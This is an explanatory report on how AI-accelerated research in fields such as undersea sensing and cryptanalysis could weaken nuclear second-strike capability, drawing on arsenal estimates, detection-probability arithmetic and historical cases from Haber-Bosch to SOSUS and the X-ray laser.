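# How AI-accelerated science could shift military balances and nuclear deterrence

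## What does nuclear deterrence rest on, and how could a discovery weaken it?

Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent an attack by threatening the attacker with nuclear retaliation. The threat holds only if enough weapons would survive a first strike, and that depends on certain facts of science and engineering. Submarines can hide because seawater is almost opaque to radar. The codes that protect military orders rely on mathematical problems that nobody is known to solve quickly, and no state has built a shield that would stop a large missile attack. Artificial intelligence may speed up research, which could overturn one of these facts while the forces that rely on it are still in service.

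### Deterrence and the second strike

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that an attack would probably fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even a successful attack would bring it more harm than gain. Nuclear weapons deter mostly by punishment, which a state cannot threaten credibly if an opponent can destroy its weapons before it uses them. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that a first strike would be suicidal so long as both sides keep this ability. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that this also limits political pressure. The American economy is about fifteen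 times the size of Russia's, yet the US government can press Russia only so far on the matters Russian leaders care about most, because they can always raise the risk of escalation.

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), complain that people often conflate the two. A state might strike a few missile bases to punish or coerce an opponent without expecting to disarm it. The distinction matters because a scientific advance could make counterforce far more effective without making a disarming strike possible.

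States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers), concealing them, and keeping many of them in different places. Lieber and Press described these methods in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) and argued that technology was making them less effective. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo; by 2017, on their unclassified models, the chance was about 90 per cent. This increase came from more accurate submarine navigation and better missile guidance rather than a single invention, and it showed that silos had been safe largely because the warheads aimed at them were inaccurate.

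Weapons that survive an attack are of no use without orders. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communications through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. In the United States, as far as the public knows, the president alone can order a launch. In Russia, the president's order needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

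Early warning systems, chiefly satellites and radars, detect an attack on its way and so let a government fire before the incoming warheads land. Russia's 2024 doctrine lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions for nuclear use, and its missiles in silos and on submarines can launch within minutes. Launching this quickly protects the weapons but exposes everyone to the risk of a mistaken launch. In 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and reported it as one.

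Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. It can fail even when both governments want peace. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give the standard case, in which one missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. A government that expects such an attack comes under pressure to strike pre-emptively, launching its own missiles before it loses them. This pressure comes from the belief that its weapons might not survive, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes belief about survival the main variable in his account. He argues that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. If he is right, a discovery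 could do harm before anyone used it, by making a government doubt that its submarines would survive.

### Where the weapons are

The nine nuclear arsenals differ a good deal in how they would survive an attack. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, except that India's submarine count includes a third, commissioned in April. Stockpile figures exclude retired warheads.

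| State | Warheads in stockpile | Land-based missiles | Missile submarines | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 long-range launchers, in silos and mobile | 13 | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| China | 620 | 775 launchers, in silos and mobile; about 200 have no nuclear role | 6 | 20 bombers |
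| France | 290 | None | 4 | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | None | 4 | None |
| India | 190 | 88 launchers | 3 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 launchers | None | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 50 launchers | 5 that may carry nuclear cruise missiles | 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | Short-range to intercontinental; numbers uncertain | None operational | None listed |

Missiles in silos cannot move, so they rely on the silo's concrete to protect them or on launching before an attack arrives. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries a missile, survives by moving and hiding. Russia and China both use mobile launchers. The United States does not because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highway. Ballistic missile submarines survive by staying hidden at sea, and bombers survive by dispersing or taking off before an attack arrives. Readiness also varies. Between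 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian, while Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its launchers, as China does with most of its warheads.

Britain has only submarine-based nuclear weapons, and North Korea, for now, has only land-based missiles. France also relies mainly on submarines, which are assigned 240 of its 290 warheads. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts about 970 of some 1,770 deployed US warheads on submarines, or 55 per cent. The Russian share is 39 per cent, and for China submarines account for roughly 12 per cent of the stockpile. A discovery that exposed the location of submarines would therefore most affect Britain and France, which would be unaffected by one that exposed mobile launchers.

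### Three ways to defeat retaliation

Lalwani sorts the threats to a second strike by when the attacker intervenes. The attacker can destroy the opponent's weapons before they launch, disable the opponent's command and control so that no order reaches the surviving weapons, or intercept the missiles in flight.

Destroying the weapons before launch requires the most information. The attacker must know where every submarine, launcher and silo is at the same moment, because a submarine that was found and then lost again can still fire. Interception doesn't require this knowledge, but the defence has to cope with whatever is launched, including decoys. Blocking the launch orders looks easier than either, since a few people and a few communication links serve the whole arsenal. For this reason, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe the American president's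 sole launch authority as a potential single point of failure.

States have long thought about that weakness, and their remedies are themselves alarming. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter. On most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Horowitz notes, however, that historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Russia's current doctrine takes another approach by including, among its grounds for nuclear use, an attack on state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. An attempt to disable Russia's arsenal might therefore provoke its use.

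The three methods also reinforce each other. A missile defence that five hundred warheads would overwhelm might stop five, so an attacker need not destroy the whole arsenal if it can shoot down what remains. A confused chain of command would leave fewer missiles to shoot down. Any judgement about a single technology has to allow for both these combined effects and the difficulty of the attack, which would require several hard operations to succeed on the same day with no chance to rehearse them against the real opponent.

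### Four fields of research

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, has a table of four fields where an advance could disturb deterrence. Pruet and colleagues chose fields with active research and a fair prospect of progress in the coming decades. The table does not group the fields by method of defeating retaliation, but most would serve one or two of those methods.

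| Field | Example of an advance | How it could help an attacker | How it could help the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and stealth | Coatings that absorb radar and infrared | Destroy weapons or command posts with less warning | Hide its own aircraft and ships |
| Undersea sensing | Quantum magnetometers, which measure very faint magnetic fields, in large numbers | Find submarines and destroy them first | Guard the waters where its own submarines patrol |
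| Cryptanalysis (defeating codes and digital signatures without the key) | A break in present codes or in those meant to resist quantum computers | Forge or discredit orders; read messages that reveal positions | Read the attacker's preparations |
| Energy storage | Denser batteries for drones | Keep drones searching for longer | Field more cheap drones to make an attack fail |

Undersea sensing bears most directly on second-strike capability because it could expose submarines, the weapons that states regard as their safest. According to Pruet and colleagues, three NATO members and Russia rely on hidden submarines for a central part of their deterrent. Cryptanalysis mainly affects the orders sent to nuclear forces. Stealth and batteries have less direct effects. Neither can find a submarine alone, but better batteries could let an underwater drone carry a sensor further. A discovery in one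 field can also advance another. For example, a superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would be a materials science discovery, but its first military use might be in a magnetic sensor.

None of the table's four examples is mainly about interception or aimed specifically at mobile launchers, though better drones would help in looking for them. A list of known research programmes is also likely to miss unexpected advances. Pruet and colleagues call their entries just a few examples and say that some of the most disruptive past advances, such as the quantum algorithms that threaten encryption, came as a surprise.

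Pruet and colleagues worry about the pace of discovery. If by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, then by 2040 the field will have made a century of progress at the old rate. The US Navy plans at least twelve submarines of the new Columbia class, and the first will not patrol before 2031. In this scenario, before the last one first deployed, the science of detecting them would already have reached a level otherwise expected decades after their planned retirement. The tenfold figure is an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues say that nobody can yet project AI's effect on science. They also work for a company that sells AI. But the mismatch they point to is real, because a navy commits to a submarine for decades and a laboratory result can arrive at any time in that period.

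### Eight submarines, and one

An attacker would need almost perfect detection to be confident of finding every submarine a state has at sea. If it finds each boat with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of finding all *n* boats is *pⁿ*. A fleet like the American one, which has 14 boats, with about two in long overhaul and one or two more in shorter maintenance, might have about eight at sea. For eight boats, the chance of finding them all is 43 per cent if *p* is 0.9 and 92 per cent if *p* is 0.99. To be 99 per cent sure of finding all eight, the attacker would need to find each boat with a probability of almost 99.9 per cent.

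The attacker must also destroy each boat it finds. If it finds each one with probability 0.99 and then destroys it with probability 0.95, the chance of eliminating all eight drops to 61 per cent. Missing even one would be catastrophic. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* counts 20 missiles on each American boat, and Kristensen and Korda put the average load at four to five warheads per missile, so one surviving boat could mean 80 to 100 warheads. By these estimates, the fleet looks very safe.

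But the calculation assumes that each boat is found or missed independently, which a scientific discovery would probably make untrue. Boats of one class share a hull design, a reactor type and a way of moving through water, so a physical trace that reveals one probably reveals them all. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one discovery or fault defeats many systems at once. In the extreme case, a new method works on either every boat or none, and the probability that it works is 0.9. The average detection rate is still 90 per cent, but the chance of finding all eight rises from 43 per cent to 90 per cent.

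A mixed case is more realistic. Let *c* be the chance that the opponent has a method that exposes every boat, and let *p* be its chance of finding each boat by ordinary means if it has no such method. The chance of finding all *n* boats is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*. If *c* is 5 per cent and *p* is 50 per cent, the total is 5.4 per cent, of which ordinary search contributes less than half a percentage point. The average detection rate, about 52 per cent here, is therefore a poor measure of the risk of losing the whole fleet.

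Adding boats does little to reduce this risk. Going from eight at sea to twelve cuts the chance of finding them all independently at *p* = 0.9 from 43 per cent to 28, but leaves the contribution of *c* unchanged. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, a Pentagon official revealed in April 2026 that the department was considering three more Columbia-class boats. These would be a hedge against better ordinary search, but would help very little against a new principle of detection. The roughly 1,930 warheads that the United States holds in reserve against technical or geopolitical surprise would have the same limitation if they were loaded onto the same submarines. Using several kinds of basing helps more because it forces an attacker to make several discoveries. A magnetic sensor that finds submarines, for example, is no use against a silo or an airborne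 bomber. However, variety does not protect against a discovery that threatens command and control, because every kind of basing depends on it.

Correlation also creates a risk for the attacker. In the all-or-nothing case, the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding no boats and facing retaliation from the whole fleet. A countermeasure that fools the sensor once may fool it everywhere. An attacker who understood this would want to know how the method might fail before relying on it, but could not easily find out without revealing the method.

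For a state with one boat at sea, the chance of finding the whole deployed force is *p*, with no exponent. That is 90 per cent where the eight-boat state faced 43 per cent, and 99 per cent where it faced 92 per cent. Common-cause failure makes no difference when there is only one boat, and finding it would not require a major discovery, since a patient pursuer or a lucky contact would be enough. Britain is in this position. It has one submarine on patrol at any time, carrying about 40 warheads, and the other boats it could send are in port or on their way in or out. The twelve F-35A aircraft that the British government announced in 2025 will not provide a second independent force, because they are to join a NATO arrangement in which the United States keeps custody of the bombs.

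## How have earlier scientific advances shifted military balances?

Several times in the past century, a scientific advance has changed what armies and navies could do to each other. Examples include synthetic ammonia in the First World War, the breaking of the Enigma cipher, microwave radar, nuclear fission and the American undersea listening network. Most such advances took years to reach the field and needed other inventions before they had much effect. Supporters of the X-ray laser predicted that it would upset the nuclear balance, but it never did.

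### Explosives made from air

Explosives require nitric acid, which manufacturers before 1914 made mostly from sodium nitrate mined in Chile. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Nitrate* (2014), Chile still supplied more than half of the world's nitrogen in 1913. Germany was the largest importer, and the war with Britain cut off its supply.

The chemist Fritz Haber had found an alternative in 1909, when he made ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst. Carl Bosch, of the chemical company BASF, turned this into an industrial process, and a factory at Oppau began making fertiliser with it in September 1913. Making explosives also required converting the ammonia into concentrated nitric acid. BASF's chemists found a cheap catalyst for that in July 1914, and the company began making the acid in May 1915.

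The Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia did a great deal to keep Germany fighting in the last two years of the First World War, but much less in the first two. Travis (2015), in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*, rejects the claim, which many people later made, that Germany would have collapsed within months without it, and his figures support him. In September 1916, two years into the war, the Haber-Bosch factory at Oppau was making 5,000 tons of ammonia a month, about 28 per cent of the total. Coke ovens supplied 8,000 tons and a rival process based on calcium cyanamide 4,700. Haber-Bosch's share grew after a second factory opened near Merseburg in April 1917, and by 1918 the two plants made about 650 tons a day, roughly four times Oppau's output in 1916.

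The Allies knew about the Haber-Bosch process, which Haber had discussed with industrial chemists in Liverpool in November 1913. They could not copy it during the war because they did not know how to build equipment that would withstand the pressures and temperatures, and competing versions did not appear until the 1920s. French aircraft bombed the Oppau plant in May 1915 without stopping production. The Allies mainly kept shipping nitrate from Chile, and German submarines then threatened those shipments. Pruet and colleagues cite Haber-Bosch as a case in which technology freed a state from dependence on an imported resource and slowly weakened the arrangements built around that resource.

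### Codebreaking and radar in the Atlantic

The German armed forces enciphered their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out its internal wiring in December 1932, with help from documents that French intelligence had bought from a German official. Within weeks the Poles were reading German army messages. In 1938 the Germans made the machine too hard for the Poles to break with the resources they had. In July 1939 the Poles gave their methods to Britain and France.

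British codebreakers at Bletchley Park began reading U-boat messages regularly only in mid-1941, after the Royal Navy had captured Enigma machines and key documents at sea. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' machines, which shut the British out for about ten months. Cote (2003) writes in *The Third Battle*, a history of anti-submarine warfare written for the US Naval War College, that the Allies read naval Enigma intermittently for the first three and a half years of the war and continuously after that. The decrypted messages let the Allies steer convoys away from U-boats and later send aircraft and ships to attack the U-boats.

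The effect of Allied codebreaking on the Second World War is hard to measure because there is no war without it to compare. Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence, thought that it shortened the war by at least two years. The Germans never accepted that the Allies had broken their codes. They also broke Allied codes, and intermittently read messages about convoys for the first three years of the war.

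The cavity magnetron generates powerful radio waves about ten centimetres long, short enough for a small aerial to pick out a surfaced submarine. John Randall and Harry Boot first ran one at the University of Birmingham in February 1940. By September, a radar on the English coast had detected a surfaced submarine 11 kilometres away, according to a University of Edinburgh lecture (2024). An early manufactured version produced 3 kilowatts, and by 1941 the power exceeded 100 kilowatts.

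Escort ships carried the new magnetron radar from 1941, but anti-submarine aircraft did not use it until early 1943. One reason, according to Historic UK's *The Cavity Magnetron*, was the fear that the Germans would recover a magnetron from a crashed aircraft. Until then the aircraft used an older radar with a wavelength of 1.5 metres. The Germans captured a set in spring 1942 and gave U-boats a receiver called Metox, which detected the radar in time for them to dive. Bernard Lovell, a physicist who worked on airborne radar, recalled in a Web of Stories interview that attacks on U-boats then fell almost to nothing, while the Allies were losing half a million tons of merchant shipping a month.

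Metox could not detect ten-centimetre waves. *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a declassified history by the US Navy's codebreaking section, OP-20-G, describes the German response, drawing largely on decrypted U-boat messages. On 7 March 1943 the captain of U-156 reported a new kind of radar and called Metox useless. He was right, but his superiors pursued three wrong explanations. They first thought the radar pulses were outside the range of human hearing, and added a visual indicator to the receiver. Then they suspected infra-red detectors and covered U-boats with special paint. In August they banned Metox altogether because they feared aircraft were homing in on its emissions.

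U-boat command had identified the real cause by September 1943, months after the German air force recovered a magnetron from a bomber shot down near Rotterdam in February. The first German receiver for the new wavelength was fragile and gave very little warning until a better aerial arrived in February 1944. The Allies' advantage lasted about a year, and for most of that time they could read the messages in which the Germans discussed their mistaken theories.

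The Allies sank about 40 U-boats in May 1943, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German navy, withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. The magnetron was only one cause. Cote considers radar-equipped aircraft the key to the victory, and the combination of codebreaking and radio direction-finding almost as important. The aircraft mattered most once long-range bombers had closed the gap in mid-ocean air cover that spring. Other arrivals of the period included escort carriers, forward-firing weapons and torpedoes that homed on sound, according to the Naval Submarine League. Numbers also helped the Allies, since the Royal Navy alone had about 875 escorts with sonar, while Germany's operational U-boat fleet peaked at 240 in March 1943.

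### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. All four published in early 1939, so physicists in every major power could see that a bomb might be possible. The United States tested one on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month.

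The American atomic bomb project began with a $6,000 grant and ended up costing about $2 billion. Most of the money paid for plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, rather than for the laboratory that designed the weapon. The bomb let a single aircraft destroy a city, a task that had previously taken hundreds. Historians disagree about how much the bomb contributed to Japan's surrender, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week as the two bombings.

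No defence against the bomb existed, so the Soviet Union built its own. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied design information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded from this that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and warned Stalin.

The first Soviet nuclear test, on 29 August 1949, came about four years earlier than American intelligence had considered most likely. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion, but some senior officials in Washington did not believe the result until they saw further intelligence. The test ended a four-year American atomic monopoly, which the United States had not used to attack the Soviet Union.

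### Listening for Soviet submarines

The American Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) is the closest of these cases to this report's question because it exposed submarines that relied on staying hidden. *Fixed Sonar Systems* (Howard, 2011) traces it to discoveries about how sound travels through seawater. The most important concerned a deep layer where sound travels slowest. Sound that leaves this layer bends back towards it, so low-frequency noise can travel thousands of kilometres. American scientists confirmed this experimentally in 1944.

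The US Navy laid lines of underwater microphones, each about 300 metres long, in the deep layer and connected them to stations on shore, where it listened for steady tones from pumps, gears and propellers. Random ocean noise at a given frequency averages out over time to a steady level, and a submarine's tone raises that average. Filtering out all other frequencies and averaging for long enough makes even a faint tone detectable. Early experiments relied on the noise that ships' propellers make across many frequencies, and had a range of about 100 miles. With the filtering, Cote reports, the same microphones could sometimes detect a vessel on the far side of an ocean.

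The navy installed the first trial line in the Bahamas in 1951 and had covered both American coasts by 1958. The Office of Naval Research's *The Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS)* dates the first successful long-range detection to 1962, and a Naval Submarine League article describes detections that summer of a Soviet diesel submarine and then a nuclear one. Coverage was still patchy. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Americans did not detect five Soviet submarines sailing for the Caribbean until the submarines met the ships blockading Cuba.

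By 1974 the SOSUS listening network had 22 installations. The Soviet ballistic missile submarines that entered service from 1968 were noisy, and their missiles' short range forced them to cross the network's listening lines to reach targets in the United States. Even so, SOSUS never made a disarming strike possible, because the Soviet Union kept most of its long-range warheads on land.

Two Soviet countermeasures to SOSUS eventually worked. In the 1970s the Soviet navy introduced missiles with a range of about 4,000 miles, which submarines could fire from home waters without crossing the SOSUS lines. It also learned to build quieter submarines. The Victor III attack submarine, first deployed in 1978, surprised the US Navy, and by the mid-1980s the Akula class could evade SOSUS. American planners had expected quiet Soviet submarines since the early 1960s and were still waiting in 1976, even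 though quieting required no scientific breakthrough. Robert Morse, a senior navy official, testified in 1965 that there was "no real magic in the technology", only many small engineering steps.

The Soviet Union may have been slow partly because it did not know how exposed its submarines were. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold secrets to Moscow from 1968 until his arrest in 1985. DOSITS's *The Cold War* credits his spy ring with helping the Soviets learn how well SOSUS worked, and Cote writes that the ring's information showed them how vulnerable their missile submarines were. About ten years passed between Walker's first sales and the Victor III, which suggests that the problem was much harder to fix than to learn about.

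### The laser that never worked

A nuclear explosion in space releases an intense burst of X-rays. In the late 1970s, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California proposed surrounding a bomb with thin rods. The burst would excite the atoms in each rod, and the rod would emit a narrow X-ray beam just before the explosion destroyed it. If each rod were aimed at a different missile, one bomb might destroy dozens. An underground test in November 1980 appeared to show the effect.

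The physicist Edward Teller promoted the X-ray laser in Washington, and in March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. That December, Teller told the president's science adviser that the laser was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, thought this claim was seriously exaggerated and tried to correct it. Physicists at Los Alamos, Livermore's sister laboratory, then found that the measuring instruments glowed during the tests and made the beam seem brighter than it was. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that researchers still had to establish much of the basic physics before anyone could judge the laser as a weapon. The government ended the X-ray laser programme in 1992.

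A countermeasure to the X-ray laser was available before the laser itself. Because the atmosphere absorbs X-rays, a missile whose engines burned out at a lower altitude would have been out of the laser's reach during its most vulnerable stage. Soviet scientists argued publicly that such countermeasures would cost far less than the defence, but their government still took the wider programme seriously. No missile-defence system of this kind existed by the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, yet Mikhail Gorbachev would agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if the United States confined its research on such defences to the laboratory. The talks collapsed when Reagan refused.

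### From discovery to use

The table gives the intervals for all six cases. The durations are approximate, because most of the advantages faded gradually.

| Advance | Discovery | First military use | Interval | How long the advantage lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haber-Bosch process | 1909 | Nitric acid for explosives, May 1915 | About 6 years | Beyond the end of the war |
| Breaking of Enigma | December 1932 | Army messages, early 1933; U-boat messages, mid-1941 | Weeks; over 8 years | Until 1945, with gaps |
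| Nuclear fission | December 1938 | Test, July 1945 | 6 years 7 months | 4 years |
| Cavity magnetron | February 1940 | Ships, 1941; anti-submarine aircraft, early 1943 | About 1 year; 3 years | About 1 year against U-boats |
| SOSUS | Deep sound layer, 1944 | Detection of Soviet submarines, 1962 | 18 years | About 20 years |
| X-ray laser | Apparent success, November 1980 | Never | None | None |

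The intervals depend on which events count as the discovery and the first use. The interval for Enigma could be a few weeks or more than eight years. The figure for SOSUS includes several years when the network was working but few Soviet submarines came within range.

Wartime money clearly shortened the later stages. In peacetime, BASF took four years to turn Haber's apparatus into a factory. During the war, the state subsidized the company and promised to buy everything it made, and BASF shipped its first ammonia from Merseburg eleven months after construction began there. Work on the atomic bomb also sped up. Almost four years passed between the discovery of fission and the US Army's takeover of the project in 1942, but the Army tested a bomb less than three years later.

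Money helped less when the obstacle was a choice about priorities. The Allies closed the mid-Atlantic gap in air cover with long-range aircraft that British and American air commanders wanted for bombing Germany, and more spending on radar would not have settled that dispute. Money could not make the X-ray laser work either, because the physics was not what its supporters had hoped.

In most of the successful cases, much of the time between discovery and use was spent on engineering, construction and fitting equipment rather than research. AI that sped up only laboratory work would have saved a modest part of the six years Haber-Bosch took, and little of the time the magnetron took to reach aircraft. It might have saved more time on the atomic bomb, because physicists spent years working out how much uranium a weapon would need and how to detonate it.

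None of the five successful discoveries was enough on its own to shift a military balance. Turning ammonia into explosives required a second catalyst, and radar needed aircraft with enough range. Fission came closest to being enough, because nothing could stop the resulting weapon, but it too required new industrial plants and a bomber that could carry the bomb to Japan.

### What made an advantage last

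The advantage was briefest where the opponent could respond with a small piece of equipment. The Germans needed only a new receiver to detect centimetric radar, and could fit it to existing U-boats. The advantage from SOSUS lasted much longer because countering it required a new generation of submarines, built to standards that Soviet shipyards struggled to meet. Ballistic missile submarines would be just as slow to replace today. The Soviet example also suggests a faster response, because longer-range missiles let submarines avoid the sensors without becoming quieter.

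Secrecy prolonged several of these advantages, though it seldom concealed the underlying science. Anyone could read about fission in 1939, and the Allies knew that Haber had synthesised ammonia. It was more valuable to hide that a method was already in use and working. The U-boat command lost six months because it misunderstood why the Allies were finding its boats, and it trusted Enigma until the end of the war.

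Keeping a detection technology secret meant using it less. The US Navy protected SOSUS by restricting who received its information. Aircraft and submarines sent to follow up a detection used only passive sensors, which listen without transmitting, and crews often practised on diesel trawlers, which sounded like submarines running their diesel engines. Britain kept the magnetron out of some aircraft for almost two years. A state with a new way to find ballistic missile submarines would also have to choose between using it fully and keeping it secret.

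### Forgotten failures and hidden successes

Precedents like these can help explain how a scientific advance shifts a military balance, but they are a poor guide to how often such shifts happen or how likely the next one is, because people mostly remember the discoveries that succeeded. If only one in twenty promising military discoveries worked, a history of the successes would leave out the other nineteen.

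Less famous advances from the same wars did less to shift the military balance. Between the wars the Royal Navy developed active sonar, which finds a submerged submarine by bouncing sound off it, and believed it had largely solved the U-boat problem. The sonar worked, but the Germans attacked on the surface at night, where it was useless. Between June and October 1940, 30 per cent of the shipping Britain lost was in convoys that the sonar was supposed to protect. Haber also organised the first large-scale attack with chlorine gas, in April 1915. It caused panic and thousands of casualties, but the British had replied with chlorine by September, and Travis concludes that gas had hardly any influence on the outcome of the war.

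Unlike these cases, the X-ray laser failed as science. Its history shows that early reports can be wrong even when they seem well supported, since a respected laboratory had test data and a famous physicist vouched for the result, but the instruments were in error. Anyone who judged the chance of a breakthrough in 1983 by its supporters' confidence would have greatly overestimated it.

The most relevant test case is non-acoustic detection, which means finding a submarine by something other than sound. A submerged submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field and leaves a wake that may alter the temperature, chemistry or surface of the water. Aircraft carried magnetic detectors in the Second World War, but these worked only at very short range. During the Cold War the Soviet Union, whose sonar lagged behind, invested heavily in other methods. It fitted wake sensors to attack submarines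 and studied whether radar could detect a submarine's effect on the sea surface. The United States investigated the same effects, partly to find out whether its own submarines were at risk. Despite decades of work, neither country is publicly known to have developed a system that could track ballistic missile submarines across the open ocean.

The qualification "publicly known" matters because secrecy biases the record in the other direction. The British government concealed the breaking of Enigma until the 1970s, so earlier histories of the war in the Atlantic left out one of the main reasons for the Allied victory. A successful method of finding submarines would be kept at least as secret. Some evidence suggests that the United States did not have one by the late Cold War. In 1986 Admiral Kinnard McKee, who directed the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, predicted that eventually "nobody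 will be able to find a submarine with anything". McKee had an interest in promoting submarines, but he was also well placed to hear of any method that worked.

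## Is AI speeding up the sciences that matter to weapons?

Defence planners assume that science will advance at roughly its usual pace while a weapon is in service. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) argues that AI will upset the match between how fast a state builds and replaces its weapons and how fast science gives an opponent new ways to defeat them. Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote the paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Pruet is also the lead author of OpenAI's paper on AI and international security, so the two papers are not independent.

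Weapons development is certainly slow. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. The US Navy formally began building the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, and Generous and colleagues expected it to be finished in 2031, based on a March 2025 schedule. The navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century, so its designers had to guess what sensors an opponent might have in the 2070s or 2080s.

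The comparison leaves out that the opponent would also take a long time to put a discovery to use. A new way to find submarines must first become a working sensor and then a network of them, and the American SOSUS listening lines took most of the 1950s to lay. The opponent could use a discovery almost at once only if it needed little or no new equipment, as might be true of a method for breaking a code.

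### Three extrapolations

To show that science has sped up, Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 who extends the trends of the time to estimate when recent AI results in protein structure, weather simulation and materials would have arrived.

A protein is a chain of molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. In a regular competition to predict these shapes, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, predictions would not have matched the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved in 2020 until the 2070s, about 50 years later. That estimate assumes accuracy would have risen by the same number of points each year. If it had instead grown by the same percentage each year, it would have passed 80 per cent in about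 2040, and AlphaFold would have been about 20 years early.

This is still the best of the three measures, because the judges compare predictions with structures that laboratories have measured. But knowing a structure is only one step towards a drug. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, a series of blog posts, notes that AlphaFold sped up one stage of research while experiments and clinical trials stayed slow. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, calling it "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure counts the labour of measuring every structure by hand, which nobody would have attempted. Estimates for the same achievement are therefore 20 years, 50 years or a billion years, depending on the measure used.

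The weather example is FourCastNet, a neural network that produces forecasts 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a conventional model would take about 23 years, until 2045, to become that much faster. Generous and colleagues think even 2045 is too early, because conventional simulations are hard to run efficiently on modern chips. But the comparison measures only speed, and a faster forecast may be no more accurate. Generous and colleagues also treat weather as representative of the simulations that weapons designers use, but FourCastNet learned from decades of weather records, and no comparable record exists for nuclear explosions.

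For materials, they compare the nearly 400,000 new stable compounds identified by an AI search with the roughly 2,500 a year found by earlier methods, which would have needed 160 years to find as many. This is the weakest of the three measures because the compounds are mostly computer predictions, and researchers still have to make them and find uses for them.

None of the three figures measures progress towards a working weapon or sensor. They also come from three of AI's best-known successes, so they are weak evidence about the typical field. Generous and colleagues concede that, as far as they knew in November 2025, AI had not produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they add that any state with one would hide it. They are more convincing on the narrower point that such advances are hard to forecast. An analyst in 2015 would have had no sound basis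 for expecting any of these results within a few years, and a defence planner today is in the same position.

### A century of sensing in ten years

Pruet and colleagues apply the same idea to submarines. In their scenario, undersea sensing advances ten times faster starting in 2030, so by 2040 it reaches the level otherwise expected in 2130, about fifty years after the last Columbia-class submarine is due to retire.

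The factor of ten is an assumption. AI companies have used the same ratio. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. These are a goal and a forecast from people who sell AI, and they don't cover research on the sea.

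A speedup much smaller than tenfold would still matter to a submarine that serves for forty years. Suppose the last boats retire in about 2080. If sensing advances ten times faster from 2030, by 2035 it reaches the level otherwise expected in 2080. If it advances only twice as fast, it reaches that level by 2055. That allows 20 more years to respond, but many of the boats would still have decades of service left.

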